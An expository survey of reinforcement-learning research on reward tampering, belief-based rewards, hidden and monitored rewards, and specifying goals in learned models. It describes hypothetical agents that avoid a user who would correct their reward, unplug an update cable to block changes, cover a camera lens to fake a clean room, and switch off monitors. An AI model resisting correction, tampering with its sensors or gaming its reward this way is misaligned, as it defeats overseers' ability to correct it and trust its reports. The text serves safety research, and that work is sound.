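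Hibbard presents two examples but no general proof. He notes that the agent keeps its sensor clear only because it needs the information, so further observations have no value to it in a deterministic world that it has modelled accurately. The same happens temporarily in his own example, where one look after each random draw tells the agent the value until the next draw. In between, it earns the same with the box on or off. The cleaning robot likewise earns 0.50 for either Cover or Wait. A belief-based reward removes the gain from deceiving a sensor, but a designer who wants the sensor working for other reasons has to provide for that separately.

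The formulas in Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show where the gain disappears. Let B stand for the agent's own probabilities. An agent that maximises a reward signal r values an action at

Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r, summed over all s and r

An agent that maximises a utility u over states values it at

Σ B(s | a) u(s), summed over all s

In chess, the first agent does best by reaching a state in which its sensors always show a win. The second agent's formula doesn't include the reward signal, so only the position on the board counts. Everitt and Hutter compare the two with people's answers to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies pleasant delusions. Only the first agent would enter the machine. However, the second agent's designer has to write u in terms of the agent's internal states, which may be very hard if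 the model is a neural network.

### When the model changes

Hibbard proves that an agent will keep its present utility function if it uses that function to judge possible changes to itself. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. But a learned model is supposed to change as evidence arrives, and a belief-based reward depends on how the model represents beliefs.

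In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might reverse the order and represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward equal to the first number would then fall from 0.9 to 0.1, although nothing in the world has changed. The reward would now increase with the model's confidence in state 2 instead of state 1.

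An agent's response depends on whether its planning takes such changes into account. Everitt and colleagues first study this choice for changes to the reward function, in another version of their grid world. The function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and a user in the grid corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that plans for future changes avoids the user, because a correction would make it stop gathering rocks and so lower its reward under the present function. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if the present function will govern all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, and it passes by, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

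Claims 8 and 9 apply the same distinction to the predictive model that produces the beliefs. According to Claim 8, an agent that plans for future changes to this model may have an instrumental goal to preserve it, since a new model could lead the agent to act against its present reward. According to Claim 9, an agent that ignores these changes has no instrumental goal to influence its model. It evaluates every future with its current model, so altering the model cannot raise the reward it predicts.

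Suppose the cleaning robot runs for ten steps and that Soil is one of its actions. Its reward is the first number in its belief state, and that number currently stands for "clean". After the first step, engineers will install an update that reverses the order of the numbers. The robot can start cleaning at once or spend the first step unplugging the update cable.

- If the robot plans for the update, it predicts that its later self will soil the room. Judged by its present model, cleaning first earns 0.90 in total, because the room will be dirty for the other nine steps. Unplugging the cable and then cleaning earns about 9.4, so the robot pulls the plug.
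- If the robot ignores the update, it predicts about 9.9 for cleaning from the start and 9.4 for unplugging the cable first. It leaves the cable alone.

In the second case the update goes ahead, and the robot then soils the room for nine steps. Ignoring future changes removes the robot's motive to block an update, but the designer still has to revise the reward function when the representation changes, to keep it matched to the task. The robot's planning has to ignore those revisions too. An agent that ignores changes also will not protect its model from accidental damage.

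Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the robot's model and treated the robot differently because of it, the robot might gain by changing the model.

Claim 9 also concerns only the agent's motives. Everitt and colleagues add two requirements for the reward to encourage the intended task. One is that the reward function must interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent may seek beliefs that it mistakenly rewards. They think correct interpretation is possible in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between world states and belief states. Finding the relevant objects in a learned model is a separate problem for the designer.

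The other requirement is that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Representing something that never affects observations, such as the load in Baisero and Amato's corridor, doesn't help a model predict them. Giving reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is done can help here, because it encourages the agent to check. In the fake diamonds example, the agent's view is clear at the start and the agent can clear it again later, so keeping track of the real diamonds does help a model predict observations.

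### When the model is wrong

An agent's model can be wrong even when the agent has no incentive to corrupt it. Suppose the agent uses the earlier filter, which treats a covered lens as a clear one but is otherwise accurate, and its reward is the probability the filter assigns to the room being clean.

| Action | Reward that a planner with this model predicts | Average reward after the camera's report | True chance that the room is clean |
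|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cover | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A planner that uses the faulty model chooses Clean. Under that model, a robot that covers the lens will see "clean" half the time and end up with a belief of 0.95, and "dirty" half the time and end up with 0.05. The average is 0.50, the same as for Wait. Beliefs average out this way under a faulty model as well as a correct one, as long as the planner also uses that model to make its predictions. Such a planner therefore never predicts a gain from changing the reports alone.

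Training is based on the rewards the robot actually receives, which average 0.95 for Cover and 0.90 for Clean, so the robot learns to cover the lens. The reward function, the filter and the room are the same in both cases, so the protection from a belief-based reward depends on how the agent uses the reward.

Many agents fall between these two. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report notes that some safeguards need access to an agent's explicit model of its environment, and that the line between agents with and without such a model is blurry, since an agent that only learns how much reward each action brings may form a model implicitly. Conversely, a planner that learns from experience to predict its reward, instead of computing it from predicted beliefs, will predict 0.95 for Cover and choose it.

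A planner that computes its reward from predicted beliefs is also vulnerable to some errors in its model, and a picture that somebody else has put up can still deceive it. After one false report of "clean", a robot's belief that the room is clean rises from 0.50 to 0.95, so it expects further cleaning to raise the chance of a clean room by only 0.04. If cleaning uses electricity worth 0.05, the robot stops, although cleaning would actually have raised the chance by 0.40.

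A different error in the model would make the planner cover the lens. Suppose the robot has learned its model only from camera reports, in which "clean" always follows Cover. It might have learned that the picture blinds the camera, or that the picture cleans the room. With the second model, the planner predicts a reward of 1.00 for Cover and chooses it. A planner is therefore protected if its model omits the effect of tampering on the sensor, but not if the model represents that effect as a change in the world.

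Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about models that are wrong in general, but it has less force against the cleaning robot. The robot's model is right about everything it does in ordinary work, so no simpler failure would warn the designer before the first time the lens was covered.

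### The easy part and the hard part

Some researchers divide the delusion box problem into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is to design an agent that avoids any delusion its model represents correctly. Computing reward from the model solves this, because the agent then does not plan to use the box and gets no extra reward if it enters one by accident, as long as the model correctly represents what has happened. The hard part is to get some assurance that the agent also avoids delusions its model does not represent correctly, since nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the real world.

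Learning reduces the hard part but does not remove it, as Hibbard's selection rule shows. Suppose a model that includes the picture's effect on the camera is 10 bits longer than one that leaves it out. Until somebody covers the lens, both models give the same probability to everything the robot has observed. The shorter, faulty model therefore scores 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times higher, and the rule selects it.

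Each time the robot covers the lens in a fresh room and sees "clean", the longer model gains a factor of 2 over the faulty one, because it assigned that report a probability of 1 and the faulty model assigned it 0.5. The longer model overtakes the faulty one after the eleventh covered room. A policy in training receives a reward of 0.95 for each of the first ten covered rooms and 0.50 once the filter has changed, so whether it settles into covering the lens depends on how quickly it learns compared with the filter. A planner with the faulty model expects no benefit from Cover and may never gather this evidence.

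Even then, the robot has to rule out the possibility that the picture cleans the room. Taking the picture down tests this much better than leaving it up. If the picture only blinds the camera, the first report after removal is "dirty" half the time. If the picture cleans the room, that report is "dirty" only 5 per cent of the time. A single "dirty" report thus multiplies the odds of blinding over cleaning by ten. The robot can run this test only because it can restore its view. A tampered sensor that never shows the room again provides no such evidence.

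## Can an agent pursue a reward it cannot see?

People pursue some goals without perceiving the result. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of donating to a malaria charity, since donors usually don't find out whose life their money saved. A planner with a correct model can do the same, because it predicts its reward and doesn't need to be told whether a plan worked. The cleaning robot, for example, would still choose Clean if it had no camera.

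An agent that has to learn how its actions affect the world is at a disadvantage to one that already knows. If nothing the learning agent observes depends on the reward, it cannot use experience to correct its mistakes.

### Two hypotheses and no evidence

Kosoy shows this with a problem that has two actions and in which the agent observes the same thing at every step. The reward is 1/2 in the starting state, 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad state. The agent knows all this, but not which action leads to which state.

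| Action | Next reward under hypothesis 1 | Next reward under hypothesis 2 | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a− | 1 | 0 | The same in every case |
| a+ | 0 | 1 | The same in every case |

Under hypothesis 1 the best policy is always to choose a−, and under hypothesis 2 it is always to choose a+. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so experience never changes their probabilities. The agent has not made an irreversible mistake, since one action would take it to the good state from anywhere, but it cannot find out which action that is.

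One might try to avoid the problem by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value. After each history, the agent averages the reward over the hypotheses and states that fit the history, weighted by their probabilities. This average is a linear belief-based reward, with beliefs over both hypotheses and states, so it leaves each policy's expected total reward unchanged.

However, the replacement changes the agent's regret, a standard measure of how well it learns. Regret is the expected total reward of an agent that knows the true environment from the start, minus that of the agent that has to learn. Bayesian regret averages this difference over the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities.

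Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely and γ = 0.9. Whatever the learning agent does, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, for a total of 0.5/0.1 = 5. An agent that knows the right action earns 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.5. The regret is therefore 4.5. With the replacement, even the informed agent earns only 1/2 per step, because the formula for its reward still averages over both hypotheses. The regret falls to 0, even though the learner has only an even chance of choosing the right action.

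Giving the agent more time does not help, because its regret per step under the hidden reward approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. An analysis of learning therefore has to use the hidden reward itself, and some hidden rewards are impossible to learn about.

### Rewards that an experiment could measure

The trouble in this example is that the reward differs between two states with no observable difference. Kosoy's remedy is to define states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" gives the probability of every future sequence of observations for each way the agent might act. If two hidden states give the same probabilities throughout, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. This rules out the reward in the example. (These states are close relatives of the predictions that Baisero and Amato use in place of hidden states.)

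If we look only one step ahead, with two actions and two possible observations, an instrumental state consists of two numbers, the probabilities of seeing the first of the two observations after each action. The possible states therefore form a square.

Kosoy also requires the reward to be continuous and affine. It is continuous if the probabilities over a long enough finite period determine it to any desired precision. It is affine if the reward for a mixture of states is the weighted average of their rewards. The tank that can be hot, warm or cold shows why the reward must be affine. With only one reading, nothing distinguishes a warm tank from an even mixture of hot and cold ones, so the two are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

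Kosoy's Theorem 1 connects these conditions to measurement. An experiment, in her sense, is a rule for acting that eventually stops with probability 1 in any environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The theorem has two parts:

- The expected score of any such experiment is a continuous and affine function of the instrumental state in which the experiment began.
- For any continuous and affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment, with scores between −2 and 2, whose expected score equals that reward.

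The experiment therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. A single run can be wrong, but the errors average out over many runs. The corrected camera reward is a simple case, in which the experiment is one look through a clear lens. If a picture may be covering the lens, the experiment is to remove any picture and then look.

The reward depends on what the experiment would show if the agent ran it, so the agent does not have to run it at every step. A dirty room behind a covered lens still earns 0, so the robot gains nothing by covering the lens. If the robot had no way to remove the picture, no experiment could distinguish a clean room behind it from a dirty one, and a reward for a clean room would not meet Kosoy's conditions.

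This protection works only if the designer chooses an experiment that gives the right result in every state the agent can bring about. Suppose the designer specifies "take down one picture, then look", and the robot finds a way to hang two. The experiment would then show a clean room even if there was dirt behind the second picture, and the robot would earn the full reward.

### A closed box and two kinds of ball

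Kosoy illustrates the idea with Clippy, an imaginary agent whose goal is to make paperclips. Clippy pulls levers on the outside of a box to move manipulators inside it, which can bend scrap metal into shape. Mice run around the box and wreck things. The sounds from the box give Clippy only hints of what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin its shape.

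Clippy therefore has to open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but keep it closed most of the time so that the paperclips survive. A reward for paperclips in view would instead encourage Clippy to keep the shutter open most of the time, because the reward would be zero whenever the shutter was closed.

A reward can also be hidden when the state is visible. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees the colour and position of every ball but does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot tell whether it has sorted them correctly until it weighs a ball.

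Kosoy proves that an agent can learn in problems like this one, where it sees the state but has to learn the state's reward by experiment. Her agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It then runs the experiment before drawing another hypothesis. As γ approaches 1, the bound on its regret per step shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, whereas it would shrink with the square root if the reward were visible. To halve the bound, the agent has to plan about eight times as far ahead when the reward is hidden and about four times as far when it is visible.

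The bound also grows with the time an experiment takes. The proof excludes irreversible mistakes and does not cover problems in which the state itself is hidden.

Kosoy considers a broader class of rewards that depend on the agent's history as well as the instrumental state. The example of an agent carrying a load along a corridor needs such a reward, because only the history reveals the load. The agent can estimate these rewards only if it remembers its history. These rewards also do little to distinguish an agent with a goal from one without, because for a given prior, every policy is optimal under some reward in this class. The reward for copying a known policy in Everitt and colleagues' Claim 7 works similarly.

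### When the agent does not survive to check

Some sensible goals fail Kosoy's conditions. For example, a bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its body, which would destroy the robot but give the person a chance to escape. The robot would never observe whether the person got away.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes several ways to represent a robot that can sacrifice itself to save a person. The simplest is a special observation that the robot receives at every step after its destruction and never before. Every outcome after the robot's destruction is then the same instrumental state, with the same reward, whether the person lives or dies. So the robot's decision to sacrifice itself cannot depend on whether the sacrifice would work.

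Alternatively, one could model the destroyed robot as a "ghost" that keeps receiving observations but can no longer act. The reward could then depend on whether the person survives. Kosoy considers this construction very fragile because it relies on the agent predicting observations it will never receive.

A third option is to allow rewards that no experiment can measure. The model can then contain many states in which the robot no longer exists, each with its own reward. This represents the bodyguard's goal easily, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to be able to learn. Kosoy favors adding an adviser who knows which actions are irreversible and what they lead to. The agent would consult the adviser before such actions and rely on the adviser's beliefs about what happens afterwards. She thinks learning could plausibly be guaranteed in this setting but leaves the proof to future work.

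The robot bodyguard has this problem because it has to learn. If it already had a correct model, it could compute the chance that the person escapes and act on that, just as the donor relies on other people's evidence about malaria.

### A monitor that can hide the reward

Kosoy leaves open where the evidence about the reward comes from. A more specific model, the monitored Markov decision process or monitored MDP, adds a separate source that sometimes shows the agent its reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe its parts:

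- The environment produces a reward at every step, as in an ordinary MDP.
- A monitor, which has its own states and actions, either shows the agent this reward or shows nothing.
- The monitor also has a reward of its own, which the agent always sees. It is often negative and represents the cost of being monitored.

The agent sees the state of both the environment and the monitor. Its task is to maximise the sum of the environment's rewards and the monitor's rewards, including environment rewards that the monitor hides. For example, if the monitor is a human supervisor who goes home in the evening, the agent's task stays the same overnight.

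Parisi and colleagues use a corridor to show why a standard method of exploration fails here. The corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end, and the agent starts next to the small one. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. If it values the future enough, the best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, and so to earn the reward without seeing it.

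An optimistic agent assumes that anything it has not yet tested is very good. Normally it tries the thing, sees a disappointing reward and lowers its estimate. In the corridor, it takes the small coin without pushing the button, so it does not see the reward and its estimate stays high. The large coin seems equally good but is further away, and the agent knows that pushing the button carries a penalty, so it takes the small coin every time and never learns what either coin is worth. An agent that draws a hypothesis at random, as Kosoy's does, can fail for the same reason if pushing the button is a bad move under every hypothesis. Her agent avoids this because it runs its experiments whether or not they are good moves under its current hypothesis.

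Parisi and colleagues also separate exploration from estimated value. At each step t, their agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, where N is the number of times it has tried that combination, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The combinations include collecting each coin with the monitor on, so the agent eventually pushes the button. Because log t grows slowly, the agent explores less and less often.

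An agent in a monitored MDP provably learns the best policy if two main conditions hold. Every reward must be visible in some state of the monitor, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. The second condition excludes sensor tampering. The agent can switch the monitor off, but it cannot make the monitor report a false reward.

### Rewards that never appear

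If some rewards are never visible, the agent may be unable to identify the best policy. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) call a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, every policy is optimal under at least one of these reward functions, as happens when the monitor never shows any reward.

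In an unsolvable problem, the designer has to decide what the agent should assume about the missing rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) make it assume the worst. Suppose an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. Their agent assumes the unseen thing is a snake and goes up, even if the treasure is there.

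The agent must still find out which rewards are impossible to see and which are merely hard to see. If it is optimistic about every unseen reward, it will keep trying to see the impossible ones forever, but if it is pessimistic from the start, it will give up on the others too soon. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between runs in which it pursues the task, assuming the worst about any reward it has not seen, and runs in which it tries to make unseen rewards visible.

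To choose its targets in the second kind of run, the agent estimates how likely another attempt is to succeed. After n failures, it takes the highest plausible chance of seeing the reward to be

1 − exp(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, this is 26 per cent after 10 failures and 3 per cent after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest. In their experiments, the number of these runs grows only with the logarithm of the total.

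Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound for monitored MDPs on the number of steps in which an agent falls noticeably short of the best cautious policy. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. The bound is therefore 20 times as large for a monitor that shows rewards 5 per cent of the time as for one that always shows them. Kazemipour and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve much on this dependence on ρ.

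The new algorithm clearly beat Parisi and colleagues' earlier one on 43 of 48 test problems and did about as well on the other 5. It also found the best cautious route through a grid whose monitor showed rewards only 5 per cent of the time. It needed 30 per cent fewer steps on average when the researchers told it in advance how the monitor worked. The earlier algorithm kept entering cells whose reward was always hidden, because nothing ever corrected its random initial estimates.

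That grid favoured an agent that assumes the worst, because the hidden rewards were −10, the lowest possible value. Such an agent will do badly if the rewards it cannot see are good. The algorithm also counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, which is practical only for small problems.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

Mohammedalamen and Bowling use neural networks for problems with too many states to count. In their main example, a robot waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 grid, which has more than 10²¹ possible states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it can also ask to be monitored, in which case it loses 0.2 and sees the reward for that step.

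They compared three ways for a robot to handle rewards it did not see. The first robot counted each missing reward as 0 and learned to ask for monitoring all the time. The second left those steps out of training and learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. The third trained a network to predict rewards, using the steps on which it had seen one, and then used the predictions on every step. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible total reward. The first two robots had in effect learned to value being shown a reward, although the reward was the same whether they saw it or not.

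In a second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the definition above, because the robot's observations can't rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still learned to water the plants in both halves. The network's average squared error on the right was only 1.004 times its error on the left. The robot succeeded because the network treated similar-looking plants alike, which was correct in this room.

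The same habit failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus earned a reward of −1, but the robot never saw this, and it watered cacti about as often as plants. The error ratio rose above 2 billion, mostly because the error on the left was so small. A network that predicts +1 for a cactus instead of −1 has a squared error of only 4.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 networks to predict rewards from those it had seen. The networks' predictions were similar for familiar plants but varied for new ones. The researchers then repeatedly drew 10 of the networks and improved the robot's policy using the one that predicted the lowest total reward. In the test room, the robot could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti, but some new kinds of plant grew only in the unmonitored half. Without this training, the robot watered one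 new kind 4.01 times per run, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered the ordinary plants more.

This kind of caution is better than assuming the worst about every unseen reward, because the robot keeps watering the familiar plants on the right. But it works only if the networks disagree. If they had all made the same mistake about cacti in the earlier room, averaging their estimates or taking the worst one would have made no difference. The experiment also doesn't show that leaving the new plants dry was right, since that depends on what they need.

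### Training with the simulator's hidden state

Designers can often see more during training than the finished agent will see in use. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume this and list cases where it holds. A simulator stores the full state. A laboratory can fit a robot with extra sensors, and a manufacturer may test a product with good sensors and sell it with cheaper ones. Their system uses the true states to learn a model and a filter, and its policy acts on the learned belief state alone.

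The same access allows a simulator to compute a state-based reward. The policy does not need that reward after training. If the designer trained the cleaning robot like this, the policy would receive only the camera's reports, but the reward would depend on the simulated room, so training would not favour covering the lens. (What the trained policy goes on to aim at is a separate question.)

How best to use the hidden state is less obvious. An early approach was to train one policy that sees the state and have the real policy, which doesn't, imitate it. This can fail in the Tiger problem. The policy that sees the tiger opens the safe door immediately and never listens, so the one imitating it learns to open a door at random.

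The more common approach is asymmetric actor-critic training. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts total future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted. The critic is used only during training, so it can use the hidden state even though the actor cannot.

A critic that takes *only* the state as input causes a different problem. Suppose the tiger is on the left. An agent that has heard it there several times will probably open the right-hand door, while one that has heard nothing might open either. The first agent has a higher expected return, but the critic gives both the same value because the state is the same. Listening does not move the tiger, so it appears to bring only its small penalty, even though it helps the agent choose the safe door.

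Baisero and Amato's *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* proves that a critic that sees only the state biases training. It removes the bias by giving the critic the history as well, so that the critic can predict that an agent that has listened will do better than one that has not.

Showing the critic the state was known to help in practice before anyone could explain why. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) offers an explanation for agents with a fixed form of memory and a critic that is linear in its inputs. A limited memory treats some different situations as the same, which the paper calls aliasing. A critic that sees only this memory must give all those situations the same value, which adds error terms to the bound on how far the policy is from the best one after a given amount of training. These terms vanish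 if the critic also sees the state. The paper therefore suggests that asymmetric training helps most when aliasing is severe. Because this result compares two upper bounds, it does not prove that the asymmetric method is always faster.

*Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) reviews the theory since then. A separate analysis, of critics that store their values in a table, also finds that access to the hidden state helps. Both results assume that the critic has access to the whole state, but newer work extends the method to any extra information the designer has. Nobody has yet given a detailed justification for using hidden information to train a learned world model.

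### When the critic works from an estimate

In these methods, the critic sees the state that determines the reward. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the critic does not see that state. The agent must calm a simulated chaotic system governed by an equation that describes flame fronts and thin liquid films. Its sensors are noisy and cover only part of the system. A filter maintains a set of possible states, and both the actor and the critic receive the average of that set as an estimate of the true state. The reward is highest when the system is at rest and the agent uses little force.

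Ozan and colleagues found that computing the reward from the true state made the critic's training unstable whenever the true state differed from the estimate. A likely reason is that the critic could receive the same estimate twice with two different rewards, and had no input that explained the difference. The researchers solved the problem by computing the reward from the estimate instead. This also suits a real system, where the true state would not be available. The finding concerns one training algorithm and one equation, so it does not show that every critic needs the same input as the reward.

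Their solution can also change which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose the filter considers it equally likely that the fluid at some point is moving left or right at speed 1. The average velocity is 0, so a reward computed from the average is the same as if the fluid were at rest. The true reward is lower, whichever way the fluid is moving. An agent trained on the computed reward could therefore earn a high reward for being unsure of the direction. Ozan and colleagues still used the true state to score the agent's performance, which would expose such a failure.

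A linear belief-based reward, which averages the rewards of the possible states instead of the states themselves, would avoid this. The critic would then need a measure of how widely the possible states are spread, because two sets of states with the same average state can have different expected rewards.

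## How can a designer specify reward over states the agent has to discover?

The programmers of a simulator choose its hidden variables, so a designer can find the relevant one and write a reward for it. When an agent learns its own model of the world, nobody has defined the variables in advance. Suppose the designer wants the agent to maximise the amount of diamond in the world. In a hand-written model of physics, R(s) could count the carbon atoms in diamond crystals. A learned model might describe the world with a few hundred unlabelled numbers, and the designer would have to find out which of them, if any, represent diamond before writing R(s).

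### Matching a description to a learned model

In Hibbard's proposal, the agent computes an expected state reward with its learned model, but the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything. He distinguishes three cases:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and can define utility directly on the states of a pre-programmed model.
- The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. The physical world belongs here.
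- The designer knows nothing about the environment, so a model-based utility function is impossible.

Hibbard argues that an external reward signal does not solve the last case, because a signal that accurately guides the agent's actions already contains significant knowledge about the environment.

For the physical world, he suggests writing specifications such as text, images or mathematical descriptions into the utility function. An algorithm then searches the learned model for structures that match them. A specification of diamond might include photographs, its hardness and its crystal structure. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist but does not describe one.

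In his worked example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent sees two true-or-false values, which usually follow a repeating sequence of seven pairs. The pair "true, false" occurs twice in the sequence and is followed by a different pair each time, so the visible values alone do not determine the next pair. The simplest accurate model has exactly one further variable, which is the one the specification refers to.

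The match fails if no unobserved variable in the model fits the designer's specification, or if several do. The agent must then give up or keep learning in case a match appears. With diamonds, for example, a model that has learned only how jewellery shops look may have no variable for crystal structure. Another model might have separate variables for real diamonds, stones that a jeweller would accept as diamonds, and stones that look like diamonds on camera, all of which fit the designer's photographs. This ambiguity matters little if the agent only has to recognise diamonds in a shop, but a great deal if it can make convincing fakes.

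### When a better model replaces the old one

Even a correct match may not last, because further learning can remove the matched variable from the agent's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

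A reward over observations avoids the crisis, because the agent's possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because observations are only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designer wants. He proposes translating the utility function instead, with a map φ that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s′ is

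U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) U(s)

To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction. If a state in the new model is translated into the old model, the effect of an action is predicted there, and the result is translated back, it should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree on sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds them up, and searches by computer for the two maps that minimize the total.

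His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table gives the best map he found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old square 2.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility for the right end | Utility for old square 2 |
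|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as intended, although the two models do not simulate each other well. Suppose the agent moves right from square 3 to square 4 in the new model. The old model starts from an almost even split between old squares 2 and 3 and predicts a split between old squares 3 and 4. Translating this prediction back into the new model gives a probability of only 0.36 to the correct square and 0.50 to square 5. The goal still translates correctly because the sensor identifies the right end in both models.

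De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and several of its choices are arbitrary. The total mismatch gives every state equal weight, including states that the agent will never visit. The search can reach different answers depending on where it starts, and the map above is the best of 10 runs. He also admits that the agent might reasonably stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected, though he finds this less plausible.

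The last column shows that the map can also assign values the designer never chose. The new middle square is worth half as much as square 2 only because the map splits it between two old squares. Similarly, if the old model had a single category for diamond, the new one might distinguish ordinary diamond from lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon with a hexagonal crystal structure. A map that split lonsdaleite evenly between "diamond" and "not diamond" would make a tonne of it worth half a tonne of diamond.

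The method also uses only how states behave, not their names. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a glass copy, and the old model predicts the same observations in both cases, whatever the agent does. Swapping the two states leaves the total mismatch unchanged, so the method cannot determine which of them should correspond to the new model's diamond. Kosoy defines states by their observable consequences, which removes this ambiguity, but only by giving the diamond and the copy the same reward.

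### Whose concept of diamond?

De Blanc's corridor has an old model that somebody wrote down, but more often the goal starts as a concept in a person's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values mostly depend on latent variables, which people infer instead of observing directly, such as trees or another person's happiness. People also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates, as the malaria donor example showed.

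Specifying reward over a latent variable is difficult because the variable is defined only within a model. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world can satisfy that value. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to a variable in a person's model, and what makes the correspondence correct. An agent that plans with the person's model will repeat the person's mistakes, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in the agent's own, better model. For example, a buyer's concept of diamond probably corresponds to a kind of carbon crystal, while the healing power that some buyers expect from crystals has no such counterpart.

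A capable agent may know exactly what the designer means by "diamond", but the designer still has to connect the reward to that knowledge.

*The Pointers Problem* does predict that some concepts will carry over. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that explains everything the observations have in common, so once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if each observation alone determines her variable.

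One half of the proof is short. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially explains everything the two have in common. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either observation alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large enough piece of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, distant pieces carry no further information about each other. A stone's crystal structure also looks like a good candidate because any chip of the stone reveals it, but the stone's owner does not, because a chip doesn't show who owns the stone.

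The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, but for some sets of observations, no variable meets those conditions. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. It also requires the agents to agree about the observations, and they may not agree when an artificial agent predicts better than people can.

### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

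If the agent's model does represent diamond, the designer might train the system to report what the model represents. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this idea with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A neural network predicts what the building's camera will show after each possible plan, and a planner chooses the plan whose predicted video people would rate best. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The network must have information about the tampering to predict the video correctly.

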